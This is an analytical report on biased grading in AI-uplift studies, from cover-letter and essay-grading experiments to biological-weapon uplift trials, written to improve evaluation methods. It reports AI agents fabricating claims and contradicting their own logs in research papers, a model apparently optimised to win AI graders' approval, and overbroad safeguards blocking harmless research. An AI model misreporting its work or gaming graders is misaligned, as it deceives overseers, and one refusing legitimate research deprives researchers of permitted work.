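Several models also gave their own letters high scores when the CV was visible. The table shows how far each model's letters scored above an evaluator's average.

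| Writer | Scored by itself | Average of all nine evaluators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

Pagan and colleagues describe the full amount in the first column as self-preference. The last column is a better estimate of self-preference, though slightly too low because the average includes the model's score for its own letters. By this measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash showed little self-preference, since the other evaluators rated its letters almost as highly.

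The researchers also estimated how much the evaluators' letter scores depended on the candidate's substance, which they measured by the score the same evaluator had given the CV alone. They measured features of each letter, such as length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement. Stronger candidates tended to get letters with different features from those of weaker candidates, so substance and letter features overlap as explanations of the scores. The researchers divided the overlap with the Shapley method, which averages what each explanation adds over every order in which the two could enter the calculation.

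Suppose substance alone explains 50% of the variation in scores, the letter's features alone explain 30%, and both together explain 60%. Substance adds 50 percentage points if it enters first and 30 if it enters second, an average of 40. The features add 30 or 10, an average of 20. Substance therefore accounts for 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds of the explained variation.

In the actual data, after allowing for differences between jobs, substance accounted for 61% to 69% of the explained variation when evaluators saw only the letter, and the letters' features accounted for the rest. Substance's share was highest for GPT-5 and lowest for DeepSeek V3.2. When the CV was also visible, substance dominated for all nine evaluators.

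These are shares of the variation between applications, so they do not mean that a third of an application's points came from style. The features also include similarity to the job advertisement, which evaluators rewarded far more than any other feature. A letter can score well on similarity by explaining relevant experience or by copying keywords. No human recruiters read the letters, so we can't tell how much of the preference was deserved.

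In a separate calculation limited to which model wrote the letter, this factor accounted for 18.8% of the explained variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores for letters alone, compared with 7.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

Even with the CV visible, the choice of writing model could affect who made a shortlist of 25. In the worst combination, where stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more of the stronger candidates lost their places than when everyone used the same model. Ordinary variation in scoring already displaced about two.

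### When the grader resembles the assistant

Every candidate in that study had an AI-written letter. In a trial of AI assistance, only one group is supposed to use AI, so self-preference raises mainly that group's scores:

measured gain = true gain + self-preference + random error

Suppose AI improves the work by 0.3 points, but the grader gives the AI group another 0.2 because the text resembles its own. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the typical results are:

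| People per group | Measured gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

A larger trial reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. The smallest trial's interval includes the true gain of 0.3, while the larger trials' intervals exclude it. Random assignment does not remove the bias either, because it determines whose work contains the text the grader favours.

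The bias can also go the other way. When Pagan and colleagues showed evaluators only the letters, GPT-4o-mini rated its own writing style lower than the other evaluators did, although its letters were among the most popular. A trial that used it as both assistant and grader could understate the benefit of AI.

Training could make the problem worse if developers reward a model for high scores from AI graders. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at targeting what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, work done with that model could get inflated scores even from other companies' graders.

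### The same answers in rougher English

A model grader can also favour the AI group by marking down the other group's rougher prose. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Trying to keep the content the same, they rewrote every answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B graded all versions from 1 to 10.

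| Points lost compared with the original | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Essays, non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Essays, grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Essays, average | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics and programming, average change | 0.07 | 0.13 |

(The last row is calculated from the overall averages and ignores whether scores rose or fell.)

All six essay penalties were statistically significant. In the other subjects, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. If participants in a trial made similar grammar errors when working without AI, and AI removed those errors for the others, Llama would score the AI-assisted essays about 0.6 points higher even if the content were identical.

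The grading instructions told both models not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that such instructions fail and that the bias lies too deep in the models for prompts to remove. But the results show only that this instruction was not enough. The researchers did not run the same test without it, so it may have reduced the penalties.

The difference between subjects suggests that style affects a model's grades less when the model can check the answer. But the original answers were all good, so the experiment did not test whether polish can raise the grade of a wrong one. The researchers also wrote the answers themselves, and an essay rewritten in slang may lose some of its argument. Both models tested are fairly old.

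The models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.32 and 0.34. This is weak evidence that the models graded badly, because the researchers gave each question a single human score between 7 and 10, which left little variation to match.

### Automated essay scores and photo captions

Automated graders can overrate AI text without any self-preference. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) describes a study of essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test run by Hao's employer, ETS. ETS's scoring program, e-rater, which measures features such as grammar, organisation and word choice, gave AI-generated essays higher scores than trained human raters did.

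Developers trained e-rater on essays by people, in which good grammar and organisation tend to go with good reasoning. The program could therefore use them as indirect evidence of reasoning. AI writes with good grammar and organisation even when its argument is weak, so the weights learned from human essays give it too much credit. Hao recommends giving more weight to evidence and reasoning. AI models wrote the tested essays in full, so the difference may be smaller for essays that people write with AI's help.

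AI graders are not always more swayed by polish than human graders. In the caption experiment, an extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 1 point higher out of 9 from the graduate students, but only 0.5 points higher from GPT-4o. The students may have been right to value length, since a longer caption can describe more of the picture.

This difference affected the experiment's main comparison. Almog and colleagues had told some participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions and others that a person would, though both ChatGPT and human graders eventually scored every caption.

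| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Graduate students' average score | 5.07 | 4.97 |
| GPT-4o's average score | 6.05 | 6.32 |

The students scored the group that expected ChatGPT higher, while GPT-4o scored it lower. Length explains much of the disagreement. By a rough calculation, that group's extra 22 characters added 0.22 points to the students' scores and 0.11 to GPT-4o's. Without them, the group would trail by 0.12 points in the students' scores and 0.38 in GPT-4o's. In the researchers' own analysis, the group also scored lower with both graders at equal length.

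### Choosing between research proposals

Baig and colleagues tested whether models can judge substance when there is no right answer to check. In their benchmark, published in August 2026, a model predicts which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so differences in polish should be small, and self-preference should give neither proposal an advantage.

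Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. Scores from researchers outside that researcher's discussion pair favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models did no better than chance, and Fable 5 scored only 48% at low reasoning effort.

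The results were poor partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though they tested this on only 18 pairs.

The test sets a demanding standard because the researchers could discuss the proposals before settling on their scores. Before discussion, and with less confident judgments included, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% figure therefore reflects agreement on unusually clear cases. Even on those cases, the models could not reliably identify the proposal that experts preferred, so the models' scores for open-ended research work deserve little trust.

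### Evidence for the remedies

Using a grader from a different company than the assistant's is an easy precaution against self-preference, but it does not remove tastes that models share. In the job-application study, when evaluators saw only the letters, their rankings of the eleven writers for the same candidate had an average correlation of 0.63. All the evaluators disliked letters from the two small models that run on a laptop. In the Argentine trial, switching to graders from other companies changed the measured benefit somewhat but did not eliminate it.

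Comparing graders from different companies can at least show how much a result depends on the choice of model. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77% of cases when flagging answers for a safety test. The researchers had predicted at least 85%. Quality scores leave more room for judgment than such flags, so a trial that uses one model as its grader may get a different result with another.

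Itemised rubrics help most when the grader can verify each item. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also received the agents' code and logs, and its rubric included checks such as whether the reported numbers matched the records. It found integrity problems in 114 of 135 papers, most often claims about work that the agents had never done or numbers that contradicted the logs. A grader who saw only the finished papers could easily have missed these problems.

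The rubric did not rule out self-preference, however. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity, six from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, four from Claude Opus 5.5 and none from the other six agents. Its own papers may have been more honest, but a judge from another company would provide better evidence.

A vague rubric helps less. Jadhav and colleagues gave their graders descriptions of each score level, and the models still marked down informal essays. In *TASTE*, most models did worse without the researchers' rubric, but even with it, none came close to the human estimate.

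For tasks with a correct answer, the best remedy is probably to give the grader a reference answer that states what a response must contain. The evidence is indirect. Style made little difference in mathematics and programming, and GPT-4 agreed with BCG's consultants in more than 97% of cases when marking the clothing recommendation right or wrong. Remeli and Hardt's model judge, which was not given solutions, ranked models less accurately on obscure questions that it could not answer. A reference answer would supply the missing knowledge, but it is little help with a press release or a new research idea.

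Checks against human scores work for any task, but a high correlation can hide extra credit for the AI group, as noted for the Argentine trial. A more useful calculation is:

bias in the gain = (model score − human score in the AI group) − (model score − human score in the other group)

If the model scores AI-assisted work 0.9 points higher than human graders do, and other work 0.6 points higher, it adds 0.3 points to the measured gain from AI assistance, because the 0.6 points of general leniency apply to both and cancel out.

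Researchers can estimate a model's bias relative to human graders from a random sample and subtract it from the main result. If the difference between model and human scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error is about 0.28 points with 100 texts per group and 0.14 with 400. At the caption experiment's prices, three people could grade 800 captions for about $1,250, though longer texts would cost more. The correction only brings the model into line with human graders, so if they give too much credit for length, the corrected gain will still include that excess credit.

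## Trials that grade plans for biological attacks

Before releasing a model, AI companies want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They can't carry out an attack to find out, so many run uplift trials, which compare people with and without AI on a dangerous task or a safe stand-in for one. Participants usually write a plan, and experts grade it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such trials as imperfect proxies, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skills that are hard to put into words.

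Polish adds very little to a plan for a biological attack beyond making the steps clear, and it cannot make up for a wrong step. If graders reward fluency or length beyond what clarity requires, nearly all of the extra credit is polish bias. None of the reports discussed here shows that this happened, but it is a risk of the method, and some trials guard against it much better than others.

### Trials from 2024

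These trials tested models that are now far out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. RAND, a US research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot, and experts rated how viable the teams' attack plans were. The chatbots dated from summer 2023 and sometimes refused to help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in ratings, meaning that if the chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 64% of the time.

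OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, each about a different stage of making and using a weapon. An outside expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 with a rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again.

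| Average gain with GPT-4 | PhD biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | no clear gain | no clear gain |

None of the gains was statistically significant, but with about 25 people per group the trial could detect only very large effects. If participants' average scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for each gain would be about 1.1 points. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain why they gained more than the students.

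Answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to contain more relevant details. OpenAI points out that people who search the internet don't always record a detail, even when they have found it and consider it important. The gain in completeness may therefore reflect how much people wrote down instead of how much they found out, so the score could overstate how much GPT-4 helped them learn. This could happen even if graders weren't swayed by length, since a missing detail does make a written plan less complete.

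The accuracy score was harder to inflate because a participant who missed an early step received no points for more advanced steps in the same category, however well they described them. The lack of a clear gain in innovation also counts slightly against a halo effect, which should have raised all three scores. But innovation scores were low for everyone, perhaps because participants relied on well-known methods.

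Meta tested its Llama 3 models in a similar way (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional attack, with or without Llama 3. Experts scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and the probability of success, then reconciled their scores over several rounds. Meta found no significant uplift.

### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a much larger difference. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

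| | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4 stayed below this limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out a need for stronger safeguards.

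That caution was reasonable, because the ratio depends heavily on a small group's low score. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, or if the Opus 4 group had scored 70% instead of 63%. A few generous or harsh grades could make that much difference in groups this small.

The rubric also identified critical failures, meaning mistakes or omissions serious enough to make a plan fail. Every participant's plan had at least one, so even the high-scoring plans would not have worked as written. But according to Anthropic, the plans written with Claude had substantially fewer. The lower count is better evidence of improved substance than the percentage scores, which could also have risen because Claude described the easier steps in more detail.

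### A larger trial with stricter grading

The largest trial, by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights (2026), had usable data from 527 participants who were not experts in the relevant science. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In biology, 90 people wrote a plan using a search engine and 49 wrote one with an unreleased AI model. Half of the search-engine group later revised their plans with the model.

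Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale, while experts in security and terrorism judged its practical side. Both groups estimated the whole plan's chance of success. Each plan received four to six sets of ratings, and an additional expert stepped in when the scores were too far apart.

The researchers took several precautions against polish bias. All participants filled in the same form and wrote in the first person. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the graders saw the plans. The researchers also told graders that participants had been short of time, so a plan in basic bullet points could still score fairly high for completeness if it covered the necessary steps. It would lose points for leaving out something crucial.

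Such instructions may not fully work. These also required some guesswork, because graders had to be "relatively certain" that a participant could have supplied more detail with more time, and a grader may be more willing to believe this about a fluent writer.

The trial found no material uplift for biological attacks. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it for revision. By comparison, the biologists' gain of 0.88 points in OpenAI's trial covered 9.8% of a scale from 1 to 10. A rule this strict prevents many false alarms, but it can miss a real improvement that is small or appears in only one of the two comparisons.

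The revision results are harder to interpret because nobody revised a plan without AI. Returning participants had four more hours to work, which alone could improve a plan. Only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift. After Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

Some of the ratings suggest that expertise affected how impressive a plan seemed. Technical experts, who were best able to spot scientific errors, gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 25% from security experts. For mass casualties, the estimates were 2.6% and 19.6%. The security experts may have taken the science for granted because they could not judge it, so the gap does not prove that polish swayed them. The two groups' estimates were almost the same for radiological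 plans, where the science may be easier to follow.

Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of AI-assisted chemical plans, yet the trial found no material uplift for those plans. The comparison group matters because a plan can contain expert-level instruction without being much better than one that people could write with a search engine.

### Counting critical failures

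Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave critical failures a larger role. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write laboratory instructions for producing a virus. Graders scored their work out of 96 points and also checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| | Participants | Average critical failures |
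|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Participants who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Their best protocol still had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had been below 1.8. The comparison between models is less certain, because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days instead of three.

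Counting failures gives a very different impression from a percentage score. The Mythos Preview group avoided about 76% of the possible failures, which sounds like a good result. But a plan works only if it avoids all of them:

chance of a working plan = (chance of avoiding each failure)^18 = 0.76^18 ≈ 0.7%

This calculation assumes that all failures are equally likely and independent, which is probably false. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures, the same formula gives 15%, so each failure that participants avoid can matter much more than it appears to in an average score.

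Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, used a similar approach for its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a science degree had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. One expert marked 14 parts of each plan as pass or fail. These marks made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages.

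Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been 1.1. The many zeros suggest that this rubric gave little or no credit for a plan that merely sounded convincing, since the participants' chatbots could easily write one.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't fully establish this, because it had no internet-only group and its strict rubric may miss smaller improvements. The trial is also weak evidence that Beam has less knowledge than Kimi K3, because some of Beam's users may have scored zero when it refused to answer. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%.

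### Ratings without a comparison group

Anthropic's more recent system cards rely partly on experts who work with a model and then rate how much it helped. They rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time, and feasibility from 0 to 3. The experts cannot be blinded, because they are rating help they have just received, and often the feasibility of plans they produced themselves.

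Experts who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because mistakes are harder to recognise outside one's own field. Experts also complained that the model presented speculation as confidently as established laboratory steps. Polish is most likely to mislead readers under these conditions. However, the same experts noticed many errors, so the confident tone did not fool them every time.

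The ratings can vary widely. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1 from three chemistry experts. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. But it criticises the company for relying on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, without disclosing any third-party check.

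Anthropic also ran an exercise on a harmless version of the problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Biologists worked with people skilled in using AI, and independent experts graded their plans. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that two of the three teams with a general biologist had beaten all three teams with a plant disease specialist. In the September exercise, with Mythos 5.1, the teams with a plant disease specialist did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

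Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI largely makes up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Graders may instead have missed differences in substance because every team's plan was so well written. The specialists did notice a conflict between parts of the proposed solution that the model hadn't mentioned. Still, Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because the graders were experts in the field and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so neither result is conclusive.

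### What polish can raise

The table compares how the main trials that graded written plans dealt with blinding and polish.

| | Graders per plan | Did graders know who had used AI? | Length and style |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | One, confirmed by a second | No | Noted that AI-assisted answers were longer |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No adjustment reported |
| Amazon, 2026 | Four to six | No | Same form for everyone, telltale phrases removed, bullet points allowed |
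| Anthropic, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | No adjustment reported |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | One | Not stated | No adjustment reported |

None of these trials reports testing the blinding by asking graders to guess which plans involved AI.

Polish can most easily raise scores for completeness, detail and overall impression. An AI model can easily add a paragraph to every section. Polish can also inflate estimates of a plan's chance of success, because a grader has to turn a general impression into a number.

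Polish affects the scoring of critical failures less than it affects quality ratings, because a grader looks for a particular mistake and good writing elsewhere can't compensate for it. But it can still bias the result. A writer may leave out an essential step because it seems obvious, while a chatbot lists everything, so a longer plan can avoid more failures without reflecting better understanding. A grader can also overlook a mistake if the text around it is confident and mostly correct.

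A test of models working alone shows how answer length can affect scores even under a detailed rubric. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, below the 0.81 of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers than Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.82, and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewarded. The company did not consider this a real loss of ability. If that is right, shorter answers were enough to lower the score below the benchmark. The same could happen in a trial with people, though this test does not show that it did.

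Automated scoring may not solve the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated test of DNA designs may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. The company plans to retire the test.

### Known answers and laboratory work

Polish cannot raise a score on questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the AI models did even better on their own.

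These results are strong evidence that AI can give novices correct information as well as better prose. They make it more plausible that some of the gain in Anthropic's acquisition trial was real. But answering separate questions is easier than combining the answers into a plan with no critical failures.

Laboratory trials have found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot published by Romero-Severson and colleagues in December 2025, had five novices in each group. Those with AI did slightly better, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

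In a larger randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses. AI did not significantly improve people's chances of completing the work, which was the main outcome. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

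Novices can fail in a laboratory even with perfect instructions, because they lack hands-on skill. They may handle equipment badly, miss a visual sign that something has gone wrong, or not know what to ask the chatbot. The laboratory results therefore do not necessarily show that experts overrated AI-assisted plans, even though ratings of research ideas fell once the ideas were carried out. The large gains on questions with known answers point to a lack of hands-on skill instead, since AI clearly provided useful information where polish did not count.

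The results may not conflict. The laboratory interval is wide enough to include the ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's acquisition trial, although one ratio compares success rates and the other rubric scores. The trials also tested different models, people and tasks.

In an earlier pilot in 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no apparent difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts assume. But the procedures were fairly simple, so the result may not apply to harder work.

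Researchers could separate the quality of a plan from the skill of its author by having people with and without AI write instructions for a harmless laboratory task. The same skilled technician would then follow both sets without knowing who wrote them. If graders preferred the AI-assisted instructions but those instructions worked no better, polish would be a likely cause of the preference. If they worked better for the technician but not for novices, the novices' lack of hands-on skill would explain the difference.

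### What each error costs

Undeserved credit for polish makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The developer may then add safeguards that block legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. This does not show that inflated trial scores led to the original blocks, which may have just been too broad. Anthropic still blocked some research that could also help attackers, including work in virology.

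Graders can also make the opposite mistake of marking down writing they recognise as AI-generated, and so may miss a real increase in danger. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, if graders had taken ten points off the Opus 4 plans for sounding like AI, the true score would have been 73%, or 2.9 times the internet-only score, which is above the limit of 2.8. If they had instead added ten undeserved points for polish, the true score would have been 53%, or 2.1 times the internet-only score.

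Missing a real danger would usually be the worse error, because a biological attack could kill a great many people while unnecessary safeguards mostly delay or frustrate researchers. Safeguards are worthwhile if:

chance that they prevent an attack × harm of the attack > cost of the safeguards

If an attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as the safeguards, a chance of attack above 0.01% is enough to justify them. This supports acting on uncertain evidence, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It doesn't justify tolerating biased grading, because nobody can tell how much caution an inflated score adds. A developer that wants to be cautious can openly set a cautious limit instead. If polish pushes every new model's score over the limit, the trial also can't show which models are dangerous.

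Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by limiting which users the safeguards apply to. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5.2 available to everyone, with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model. But checking applicants takes time, and some legitimate researchers may not qualify.

### What evaluators should disclose

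STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in 2025, sets out what AI companies should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It was written mainly for automated tests with fixed questions, but its grading requirements are also useful for trials that compare written plans. When people grade the answers, developers should report the graders' qualifications, how they graded and how closely they agreed. When a model grades the answers, developers should identify it, describe its instructions and say whether they checked its scores against those of people or other models.

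Gupta and colleagues note that no company's report had met all of the standard's criteria. The trials described here have similar gaps. OpenAI's second expert confirmed existing scores, which is a weaker test of agreement than two independent sets of scores. Reflection AI had only one expert apply its rubric, so it could not measure agreement. Amazon explains when it brought in another grader but does not report how often it did so.

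Agreement among graders can't reveal a bias they share, so reports should also give the average length of each group's plans, the number of critical failures, and how often graders correctly guessed which plans involved AI. Developers can publish these figures without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.
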